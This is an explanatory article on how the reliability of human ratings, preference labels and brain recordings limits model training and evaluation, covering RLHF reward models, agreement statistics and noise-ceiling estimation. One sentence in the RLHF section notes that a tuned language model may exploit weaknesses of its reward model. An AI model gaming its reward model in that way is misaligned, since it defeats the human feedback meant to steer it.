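# How the reliability of human signals limits what AI can learn from them

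## What does it mean for a human signal to be reliable?

People supply much of the data that AI systems learn from. Some raters score a chatbot's answers, for example from 1 to 7, while others see two answers and pick the better one. In a smaller line of research, scientists record brain activity while people look at pictures or listen to speech, and train models on the recordings. Here, *human signal* means anything that researchers measure from people and use to train or test a model.

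Human judgments of the same thing often differ from one occasion to the next and from one person to another. A rater who gave an answer 5 on Monday might give it 4 on Thursday, and a colleague might give it 6. The *reliability* of a measurement expresses how consistent its results would be if it were repeated, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The concept comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Psychologists have studied this inconsistency for over a century, and it also affects the human ratings that AI developers use.

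### One preference label, from click to model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the standard training method, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from several language models. A user asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. A prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer make up a *preference pair*.

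Developers collect pairs like this because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use the pairs to fit a *reward model*. As Liu and colleagues describe it, developers often take a trained language model, remove its final layer, and put in a new one that outputs a single number, the reward, for any answer to any prompt. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to people's choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

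P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes preferences with larger gaps as more reliable. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them, and a reward of 4 has meaning only in comparison with another reward.

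Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The South African label pushes the reward of the Ramaphosa answer up and that of the Zuma answer down, and the push is stronger the more the label conflicts with the current rewards. If the Ramaphosa answer's reward is already 3 higher than the Zuma answer's, the correct label changes very little. If the user had clicked the wrong button, the mistaken label would have pushed about twenty times as hard in the opposite direction.

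In the last step, developers tune a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They maximise the average reward minus a penalty, τ × KL. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better. The user's click affects the final system only through the reward model's scores.

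Because the formula makes choices noisy, two people with identical rewards and a gap of 1 between the answers will agree only 61% of the time if they choose independently (0.73² + 0.27²). *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex process and does not claim that human values are single numbers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the assumptions behind the whole procedure, namely that each person has a preference between the two answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling labels from people who disagree recovers the true signal. According to the paper, some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that the task itself helped to create, and some come from people who had no preference but had to click anyway.

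### True scores, errors and a formula from 1904

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of reliability, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed measurement, T is the *true score* and E is the error. *Reliability*, a chapter of an online psychometrics textbook, explains the true score with a thought experiment in which time can be rewound, so that the same instrument can measure the same thing repeatedly without anyone learning, tiring or remembering. The true score is the average of all those measurements. The name is a little misleading, because T therefore includes any flaw in the instrument.

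In psychology, T usually belongs to the person taking a test. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that in machine learning it belongs to the item that people label, which makes the rater part of the measuring instrument.

If errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true scores, the variances add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from true scores, Var(T)/Var(X). If the true scores of a set of chatbot answers have a variance of 1.5 and the rating errors have a variance of 1.0, reliability is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

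Nobody can observe T, so we can't compute Var(T)/Var(X) directly, but we can estimate it by measuring everything twice. Two measurements are *parallel* if they share the same true scores and have independent errors of equal variance. Because the errors are independent, the covariance between the measurements comes only from T and equals Var(T). Dividing this by Var(X) gives their correlation, so the correlation between two parallel measurements equals the reliability, Var(T)/Var(X).

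The correlation between a rating X and the true score T is higher than the correlation between two ratings, because the true score has no noise. The covariance of X and T is also Var(T), but dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives SD(T)/SD(X), the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, one rating correlates 0.6 with a second rating and 0.77 with the true score.

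A reliability figure describes raters and items together, so it may not hold for the same raters on other material. Suppose the same raters, with the same error variance of 1.0, judge answers of nearly equal quality, so that Var(T) falls to 0.25. Reliability then drops from 0.6 to 0.2. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a case with language models in place of human raters, where a standard reliability coefficient came out at 0.52. A scorer that made no errors would have got the same 0.52 on those responses, though a reader might well take the figure for the reliability of the judge.

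Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, worked out in 1904 what unreliability does to a correlation. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) gives the modern form of his attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose that the true helpfulness and true accuracy of some answers correlate at 0.70, and that raters measure helpfulness with a reliability of 0.60 and accuracy with a reliability of 0.80. A researcher can then expect to observe a correlation of 0.70 × √(0.60 × 0.80), or about 0.48. This is nearly a third lower than the true correlation, and the drop is due entirely to measurement error. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* found in simulations that differences between groups shrink in much the same way, contrary to several published statements that reliability matters only for correlations.

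Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker relays several cautions about this correction. It helps researchers tell whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated, but it doesn't improve the measurements.

Now let Y be the output of a model that gives the same score to the same answer every time. Its reliability is 1, so only the unreliability of the human ratings lowers the correlation. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a model that reproduced every true score exactly would have a correlation of only 0.77 with them. This limit is called a *noise ceiling*.

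### The rater who always prefers the longer answer

GPT-4's answer about South Africa named the right man and was also more than ten times as long as the other answer. We can't tell from the label alone whether the person chose it because it was correct or because it was longer.

A rater who chooses between responses by length alone will make the same choice when shown the same pair a month later. Test-retest consistency, the match between one person's judgements on two occasions, is therefore perfect. If nine more raters choose the same way, inter-rater agreement is perfect too. Reliability is then 1 by every definition given so far, even though the labels reflect only length.

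This is *systematic error*, which recurs in the same direction each time. *Random error* goes up as often as down and averages to zero over enough repetitions. Averaging doesn't remove the length habit because, as *Reliability* notes, the average of many biased measurements is itself biased. The labels lack *validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) draws on a strict causal test of validity, in which the attribute must exist in the thing measured and changes in it must cause changes in the score. A rater who prefers longer answers fails the second condition, since correcting the facts in the shorter answer doesn't change the rater's choice, but padding it with filler until it is the longer one does.

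Low reliability limits validity. Spearman's formula implies that a measurement cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. High reliability does not guarantee validity, though people who build datasets often reason as if it did. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. The teams' main measure of quality was agreement between annotators, but annotators can agree perfectly while all misreading the concept in the same way. Guidelines can cause this, since oversimplified or biased instructions may raise agreement, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics.

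Whether an error counts as random also depends on whether we imagine repeating the judgment with the same rater or with different ones. A rater who loves long answers and one who hates them each have a systematic error, but such errors largely cancel across many raters if these tastes balance in the pool they are drawn from. The errors don't cancel if nearly everyone in the pool prefers long answers.

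### Where the error comes from

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, names the ways judges differ. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies these terms to cancer doctors who outline tumours on scans. Some doctors consistently draw larger outlines than others, which is *level noise*. In a rater, level noise is general severity or leniency. A doctor may also differ from colleagues only on a particular type of tumour, which is *pattern noise*. In a rater, pattern noise is a taste for particular items. Fatigue or time pressure adds *occasion noise*, which *Noise* counts as part of pattern noise. Mean squared error is bias² + noise², and noise² is level noise² + pattern noise².

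A rater's severity has little effect when people compare answers instead of rating them. A harsh rater who takes a point off every answer lowers both equally, so the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula stays the same. Taste still affects the result, because someone who dislikes hedging would mark down GPT-4's answer for its caveat about changing politics but not the answer "Jacob Zuma", which has no such caveat.

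Chew and colleagues measured how much each source contributes, using a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, then reviewed the pooled labels and explanations two months later without knowing whose they were. The study counted departures from the consensus label as errors. The tendency to err varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30), and least between trials (0.22). The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, but that figure deserves some caution because the researchers used the annotation patterns themselves to decide which items were ambiguous. Four annotators are also very few for estimating how much people differ.

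### Four statistics that do not share a scale

In practice, researchers estimate reliability by having several people judge the same items. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published statistics for measuring this agreement, many mathematically equivalent. They also cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported having the same person judge an item twice. Nearly everything known about label reliability is therefore about agreement between people.

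*Percentage agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It flatters them, because some matches are luck. *Cohen's kappa* removes the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), two coders gave the same yes-or-no label to 75% of 40 articles. Their kappa was 0.47, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. With only 40 articles, the 95% confidence interval around that kappa was wide, from 0.16 to 0.73. Another pair on the same project agreed on 92.5% of articles, for a kappa of 0.83.

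Percentage agreement and kappa differ more when one label is rare. If two raters each randomly flag 5% of answers as harmful, they will agree on 90.5% of the answers, but kappa will be zero. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) therefore warns that raw agreement cannot be interpreted without a chance baseline.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even when some labels are missing, and lets the researcher weight disagreements by severity. On a rating scale, for example, a disagreement between 6 and 7 can count much less than one between 1 and 7.

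For numerical ratings, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the measure closest to reliability in the classical sense. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define its basic form as true-score variance divided by total variance. When raters differ in severity, the ICC has two versions. The *consistency* version ignores a constant offset between raters, while the *absolute agreement* version counts it as error. They recommend calculating both, since a gap between them reveals systematic error.

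These numbers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. One rater scores five answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A second rater, always one point harsher, scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

| Statistic | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Identical scores | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Identical scores, corrected for chance | −0.19 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, scores as mere categories | Disagreement relative to chance, all mismatches equal | −0.10 |
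| Krippendorff's alpha, scores as numbers | Disagreement relative to chance, by squared distance | 0.80 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Share of variance from the items, offset counted as error | 0.83 |
| ICC, consistency | Share of variance from the items, offset ignored | 1.00 |

All six values are correct. They measure different things about the same ten scores, so comparing a kappa from one study with an ICC from another cannot show which study had the better raters. Rules of thumb also differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable, while James gives 0.75 as a common threshold for strong reliability on the ICC.

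Raters can also fall below such thresholds because their items are difficult. The two people with identical rewards and a gap of 1 agreed 61% of the time. If each side of the screen wins equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and their kappa is only 0.21. It is low because the answers were close, and neither rater is at fault.

### What does unreliability limit?

Chew and colleagues state the usual view that the reliability of labelled data constrains both what models can learn and how meaningfully anyone can evaluate them. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) contains an argument that separates these two limits. If every essay grade is a true score plus random error, the errors average out to zero among essays of the same true quality. Given enough essays, a model that minimises its squared error on the noisy grades would therefore learn to predict the true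 scores, although the noise would still lower its measured accuracy. The argument depends on the errors being random, and they are not random if a rater always prefers the longer answer.

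## How is a noise ceiling calculated?

When each answer has one rating and those ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect model correlates only 0.77 with them. Researchers often collect several ratings per answer and average them, which raises the ceiling.

Averaging n measurements leaves the true scores as they are. If the errors are independent, it divides the error variance by n, so the variance of the average is Var(T) + Var(E)/n. The noise ceiling is still the square root of the reliability, now that of the average:

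ceiling = √( Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)/n) )

For the chatbot answers with a true-score variance of 1.5 and an error variance of 1.0, the ceiling rises to 0.93 with four ratings per answer and 0.98 with sixteen. Neuroscientists use the same formula for brain recordings and call Var(T) the signal variance and Var(E) the noise variance.

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, a 2026 blog post, proves that no model can score above the ceiling. A model's output depends only on the item, so it can't track errors that are unrelated to the item. Its correlation with the noisy average therefore equals the ceiling times its correlation with the true scores, which can't exceed 1. This is why researchers divide a model's score by the ceiling to get a *normalised score*, which estimates the model's correlation with the true scores. To reach the ceiling, a model must also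 reproduce any taste the raters share, such as a preference for long answers. Correlation ignores offset and scale, so a model that rated every answer two points too high could still score perfectly.

### From repeated trials to a normalised score

Researchers estimate the noise ceiling from repeated measurements. Suppose a person in a brain scanner looks at 100 images, ten times each. The scanner uses functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and records a response for every *voxel*, a small cube of brain tissue. Suppose also that a model predicts one voxel's average response to each image, and its predictions correlate 0.49 with the recorded averages.

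The *split-half* method starts by dividing the ten presentations at random into two groups of five. Averaging within each group gives two responses per image, and across the 100 images these correlate 0.50. The two groups are parallel measurements, so 0.50 is the reliability of a five-presentation average. But the model's target is a ten-presentation average, which is less noisy. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910 gives the reliability after collecting k times as many measurements:

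new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is 0.50 and k is 2, so the reliability of the full average is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The variances give the same result. A reliability of 0.50 means noise and signal have equal variance in a five-presentation average. Averaging ten presentations halves the noise variance, so signal makes up two thirds of the total variance. The noise ceiling is the square root of 0.67, or 0.82, and the model's normalised score is 0.49/0.82, or 0.60.

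The result depends somewhat on the random split, so researchers repeat the procedure over many splits. The blogger takes the square root for each split and then averages the results. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging first, because taking the root first adds bias. The method can also be very inaccurate when the correlation between the two halves is near zero or negative. The blogger's laboratory typically used it with hundreds of images, each repeated about 50 times.

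The *across-trial variance* method gives the same ceiling without splitting the data. In the example, the ten-presentation averages have a variance of 1.5 across images. Responses to the same image have a variance of 5.0 across presentations, which must be noise because the image hasn't changed. Averaging ten presentations reduces this noise variance to a tenth, 0.5. Subtracting that from 1.5 leaves a signal variance of 1.0, so the ceiling is again √(1.0/1.5), or 0.82. Maier and colleagues recommend this method for averaged responses. Their checklist of pitfalls includes dividing by n instead of n − 1 when computing the variance across presentations, which underestimates the noise and overestimates the ceiling.

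The same arithmetic works for ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a model that estimates how safe photographed places seem to people. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, so a perfect model would have a correlation of just 0.37 with one rating. With the number of ratings each image received (about seven, inferred from the Spearman-Brown formula), the ceiling was 0.737. The model's correlation was 0.262, a little over a third of the ceiling, so noisy ratings explain only part of its low score.

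### The missing square root

In the voxel example, a researcher who forgot the final square root would take 0.67 as the ceiling and report a normalised score of 0.73 instead of 0.60.

Split-half reliability is the highest share of variance a model could explain, and its square root is the highest correlation the model could reach. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, warn against confusing the two. The mistake is easy to make because split-half reliability is itself calculated as a correlation.

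The score and the ceiling can both be correlations or both be explained variance, as long as they match. The voxel model explains 0.49², or 24%, of the variance, out of a possible 67%. That is 36% of what any model could explain, and 0.36 is the square of 0.60. The error comes from dividing a correlation by a ceiling for explained variance, and it grows as the data get noisier. With a reliability of 0.25, the true ceiling for a correlation is 0.50. A model that correlates 0.30 with the data has reached 60% of that ceiling, but the mistaken calculation gives 120%.

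Van Bree and colleagues' analysis of the literature suggests that the mistaken reading is the most common. A claim that a model has nearly reached the noise ceiling is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the ceiling is the reliability or its square root.

### When each recording comes from a different person

Many brain experiments have no repetitions, because each person watches a film or hears a story only once. Researchers then treat different people as the repeated trials. Responses in sensory areas are similar across people, so researchers may average them and apply the methods above. Responses in language areas vary more between people, so researchers usually fit the model to each person separately and test it on that person's single recording.

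For a single recording, n is 1. The invented voxel's response to one presentation of an image has a signal variance of 1.0 and a noise variance of 5.0, so the true ceiling is √(1/6), or 0.41. Three methods estimate such ceilings.

*Leave-one-out correlation* compares one recording with the average of all the others. With ten recordings it gives 0.33, which is too low because some noise remains in the average of the other nine. *Trial-to-mean correlation* compares the recording with the average of all ten, including itself. It gives 0.50, which is too high because the recording's own noise is on both sides of the comparison. With 80 recordings the two methods would give 0.40 and 0.42, slightly below and slightly above the true value.

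In *leave-one-out prediction*, a more elaborate method, researchers train a linear model to predict one person's recording from all the voxels of the other people, much as they would fit an AI model to that person's brain. They repeat this with larger and larger groups, then extrapolate the prediction accuracy to an infinitely large group, assuming that it levels off exponentially.

Maier and colleagues worked out mathematically when each method fails. They assume that a film or a set of images evokes underlying response patterns, and that each voxel's recording is a weighted mixture of these patterns plus noise. In the *homogeneous regime*, the weights are the same in every recording, which is roughly true when one person sees the same images repeatedly. In the *heterogeneous regime*, the weights vary between recordings, as they do between people whose brains differ in anatomy and organisation.

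Suppose a film evokes one pattern related to faces and another related to speech. In one viewer, a particular voxel responds only to faces. Averaged over all viewers, the same voxel has a weight of 0.8 for faces and 0.6 for speech. Even with an unlimited number of other viewers, the leave-one-out correlation would be 80% of this viewer's true ceiling, because the average includes a speech response that this viewer lacks. A model fitted to this viewer can leave out the speech response, so it can score above the leave-one-out estimate.

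Trial-to-mean correlation settles at the same low value, so it no longer provides an upper bound. In Maier and colleagues' heterogeneous simulations, it fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more recordings. The split-half and across-trial variance methods also underestimate the ceiling, because they count stable differences between people as noise. That shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

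Leave-one-out prediction can in principle reach the true ceiling even when people differ, because the regression can reweight the other people's responses. In practice it needs far more data than a film provides. Each extra person adds hundreds of voxels to the regression but no extra minutes of film, so the fitted model generalises worse. The exponential curve ignores this effect and assumes that the estimates level off quickly, both of which lower the estimated ceiling. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is one reason published scores often exceed ceilings estimated this way. If so, a score above the ceiling is a sign that the ceiling was set too low, and is little evidence of how good the model is.

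| Method | What it compares | One person, same conditions | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half | Averages of two random halves, then corrected | Accurate with enough data | Too low |
| Across-trial variance | Variance across items with variance across repetitions | Accurate with enough data | Too low |
| Leave-one-out correlation | One recording with the average of the others | Too low, improves with more recordings | Too low, however many people |
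| Trial-to-mean correlation | One recording with the average of all | Usually too high, improves with more recordings | Too low once there are enough people |
| Leave-one-out prediction | One recording with a prediction from the others | Too low when data are limited | Too low in practice |

Maier and colleagues checked these results on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling, and on three real datasets. In an fMRI dataset, one participant saw 100 images 12 times each. In an EEG dataset, which recorded electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, one participant saw 200 images 80 times each. In the third, 16 people watched the first episode of the BBC series *Sherlock* during fMRI. As the number of recordings grew, the estimates from the real data changed in much the same way as the estimates from the matching simulations.

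That match supports the theory, but many different simulations reproduce the same curves, so it doesn't establish the true ceilings of the real data. For averaged responses, the true ceiling could be anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1. Even one person's repetitions may be partly heterogeneous, because electrodes shift between sessions and images become familiar. But noise that several recordings share, such as a slow drift in the scanner, looks like signal and inflates every estimate.

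When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues advise reporting the model's score as an interval from the raw score to the raw score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. A model with a raw correlation of 0.30 and an estimated ceiling of at least 0.40 would get an interval from 0.30 to 0.75. The data can't support the more impressive claim that the model reaches 75% of the ceiling.

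### The ceiling for preference labels

The usual score for preference labels is how often a model picks the answer that a person picked. When answer A's reward is 1 higher than answer B's, 73% of raters prefer A, and two raters agree 61% of the time. A model does best by always choosing A, which matches a randomly chosen rater 73% of the time, more often than a second rater would.

If a share p of raters picks answer A over answer B, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best model matches one rater with probability max(p, 1 − p), which is the ceiling. The ceiling equals the agreement rate when raters are unanimous or evenly split, and is higher otherwise.

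A real dataset mixes easy and hard pairs, and often the only published figure is the average agreement, a, which still bounds the ceiling. Let m be the majority's margin on a pair, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The majority's share, which is also the ceiling on that pair, is then (1 + m)/2. Substituting this share into the agreement formula gives an agreement rate of (1 + m²)/2.

Because m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so average agreement can't exceed the average ceiling. For the other limit, note that the average of m² is 2a − 1. The average of m can't exceed the square root of the average of m², since a variance can't be negative. Together these give:

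a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With 63% agreement, the ceiling lies between 63% and about 75%. It is 63% if raters are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. It is about 75% if roughly three quarters of raters prefer the same answer on every pair. Two datasets with the same agreement can therefore have very different ceilings, and telling them apart requires several raters per pair.

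The formula assumes that raters are drawn at random from one pool and that the model has no information about which rater it must match. A model that had learned an individual's tastes could exceed the ceiling. The ceiling is higher if the target is a majority vote instead of a single label. When 75% of raters prefer the same answer, the majority of a five-person panel will prefer it about 90% of the time.

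Researchers have often treated agreement between annotators as the most that a model can achieve. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this with simulated annotators who gave yes-or-no labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the item. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached about 0.35 with the same annotators, because it always gave the more likely label. Models could still exceed human agreement when the annotators had different thresholds for saying yes, but fell short of it when they lacked a variable that strongly influenced the annotators.

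Real systems have also outperformed agreement between annotators. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 such systems in six papers. The mistaken belief that this agreement is a ceiling can also waste effort. In 2015, a team collected a new dataset of word similarities partly because models had reached the level of human agreement on the old ones, which the team thought left no room for models to improve.

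### Why a handful of raters makes the ceiling look too high

When several raters judge each pair, an obvious way to estimate the ceiling is to average the majority's share of the votes across pairs. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) did this in *TASTE* for a dataset in which panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated graphic designs. They estimated a ceiling of 74.1%, and a small model trained on the dataset reached 61.1%.

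However, five votes can't split evenly, so the majority's share is at least 60% on every pair. If all five raters voted by coin toss, the majority would hold 68.75% of the votes on average, although no model could match more than 50% of them. Zhu and colleagues' tests show that the designers agreed more than they would by chance, but 74.1% is probably still too high, and the model may have been closer to the true ceiling than it seems.

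Selecting pairs by their votes has a similar effect. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) estimated a ceiling of 76.4% for preferences between clips from commercial speech generators, using only pairs on which listeners reached a clear majority. When the researchers randomly split each pair's 15 listeners into halves, the two halves' majorities agreed on only 53% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the clear majorities were therefore probably due to luck, and a new panel might well have reversed them.

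The agreement rate doesn't have this bias. Two randomly chosen raters per pair are enough to estimate a correctly on average, though a precise estimate needs many pairs. The range from a to (1 + √(2a − 1))/2 is less exact than a single number, but it doesn't shift upwards when there are few raters.

The uncertainty in a noise ceiling can be large when there are more than two possible labels. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled with emotions by about 3.4 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the statistical method. Estimates of the unavoidable share of one classifier's errors, using the same methods, ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible, so at least one method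 overestimated the minimum error. After allowing for careless labelling and sampling error, Inoshita claims only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

### Estimating the lowest possible error from soft labels

Machine-learning researchers often express the same limit as the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. For a choice between two labels, it is 1 minus the ceiling. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates it from *soft labels*, which give the probability of a label instead of a plain yes or no. If c is the probability that an item belongs to the first of two classes, the best classifier errs on that item with probability min(c, 1 − c). Averaging this over all items gives the Bayes error. The calculation requires neither a model nor the items themselves.

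In practice c is usually the share of raters who chose a label, so having few raters again makes the lowest error look too low. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama proved in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (2025) that, as raters are added, this bias shrinks quickly for items on which raters mostly agree and slowly for items near an even split. For a set of 10,000 small photographs sorted into animals and other things, with about 50 labels each, they showed that the bias was at most 0.28 percentage points, while the earlier bound had allowed for more than 50 percentage points.

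Ishida and colleagues found that a Vision Transformer, a modern image classifier, made fewer errors on these photographs, from a benchmark called CIFAR-10, than the estimated minimum. They first suspected that it had overfitted to the test images, but it also beat the minimum on a fresh set. The likely explanation was a difference in how people had labelled the images. The benchmark's labels came from the search terms used to find the original photographs, and people then checked them. The soft labels came from people who saw only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and were less sure what they showed. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from this second group, its error rose to the estimated minimum or slightly above. A ceiling therefore applies only to labels collected in the same way as those used to estimate it.

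The people who labelled the shrunken photographs were underconfident relative to the benchmark. If the true probability for an item is 95% but the soft label is 80%, the estimated minimum error is 20% when it should be 5%. Overconfident labels have the opposite effect. When Ishida and colleagues used a neural network's probabilities as soft labels, those probabilities were typically overconfident, and the estimated minimum error was usually too low.

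*Calibration* adjusts the soft labels to match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the items labelled 0.8 really belong to the class. Ushio and colleagues showed that even perfectly calibrated labels can give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Suppose two classes are equally common and anyone can tell them apart, so the Bayes error is zero. If every item gets a soft label of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, because half the items belong to each class, but the estimated Bayes error is 50%.

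The calibration has to preserve the differences between items. Ushio and colleagues recommend *isotonic calibration*, which sorts the items by soft label and then fits the rising sequence of probabilities that best matches one ordinary yes-or-no label per item. They proved that with enough items this gives the correct Bayes error, provided the original soft labels put the items in the right order, even if their values are all wrong. Other methods are less dependable. For example, on a dataset of clothing images, grouping the soft labels into 25 bins gave an estimated minimum error well above the error an ordinary classifier had already achieved.

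Both teams also applied their methods to peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Ishida and colleagues turned reviewers' scores into calibrated probabilities of acceptance and estimated yearly Bayes errors between 6.8% and 9.6% for 2017 to 2023. Ushio and colleagues describe this kind of figure as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. But the labels behind it are the conference's own decisions, so the figure measures how hard those decisions are to predict from the scores. If the conference consistently rejected a certain kind of good paper, and reviewers scored such papers low, the estimated error would be small.

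## How reliable are human ratings and preferences?

In the early papers on training language models from human feedback, people agreed on roughly 60% to 75% of preference pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% agreement for a study of text summaries and 73% for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Agreement was lower for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants (Bai et al., 2022). *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives 63% for agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the people who labelled the dataset. If raters choose each side equally often, the three figures correspond to kappas of about 0.52, 0.46 and 0.26.

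Later studies found the HH-RLHF pairs just as hard to judge. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) trained 33 computer science students for an hour, then had two of them judge each of 720 pairs, with the option to say that neither response was better. The two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs (a weighted kappa of 0.40) and chose opposite responses on 19%. The 50 online participants in Wu's experiment matched the original labels only 56% of the time.

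Careless raters may be one reason for the low agreement on HH-RLHF, but similar answers also lower agreement, even when raters are careful. Models from the same family wrote both answers in each HH-RLHF pair, and Shen and colleagues found that these answers resemble each other much more than those in UltraFeedback do, another popular dataset.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether people compare answers more reliably than they rate them, as developers often assume. The same students also rated each answer on its own, from 1 to 5, at a different time. Two students gave an answer the same rating 36% of the time and came within one point of each other 72%. When the researchers turned these ratings into preferences, agreement was 54% and kappa was 0.38, hardly different from the direct comparisons.

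They also found that the students mostly disagreed on different pairs in the two formats (the correlation was only 0.2), and concluded that the difficulty comes more from the task design than from particular pairs. That conclusion is shakier, because two raters give only a very crude measure of a pair's difficulty. Even when opinion on a pair is evenly split, they will agree half the time by luck. By Spearman's attenuation formula, noise like this would produce a low correlation even if the same pairs were difficult in both formats. Chew and colleagues, who had more judgements per item, found that errors varied most from item to item.

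### Experts judging research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured agreement on a much harder task in *TASTE*, a benchmark unrelated to the graphic-design dataset of the same name. They asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to judge 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team tested a researcher's preferences by comparing them with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

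Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on 53% of preferences, which is close to chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only where the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. The 68% comes from 65 comparisons, so even if these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%.

The benchmark has 92 pairs. In each pair, a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with the resulting labels 77% of the time on the 85 pairs the team could check. These pairs are the clearest cases, and agreement on proposals in general was near chance.

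Choosing the clearest cases can inflate an agreement figure, as it did for the speech clips where only clear majorities counted. The risk is smaller here because the filter uses the labelling researcher's own scores and confidence, not the votes of the people who check them. But the team tested the filters on the same data, which may inflate the result slightly. The 77% also depends on an unusual calculation. Often no single researcher in the other pair had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal separately and compared the two. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives a figure of 83% for the more usual measure, in which one other person has scored both proposals, but this covers only 50 of the pairs.

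Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 paper, matched the labels 60% of the time. Noisy labels can't explain all of that shortfall, since other researchers did much better against the same labels.

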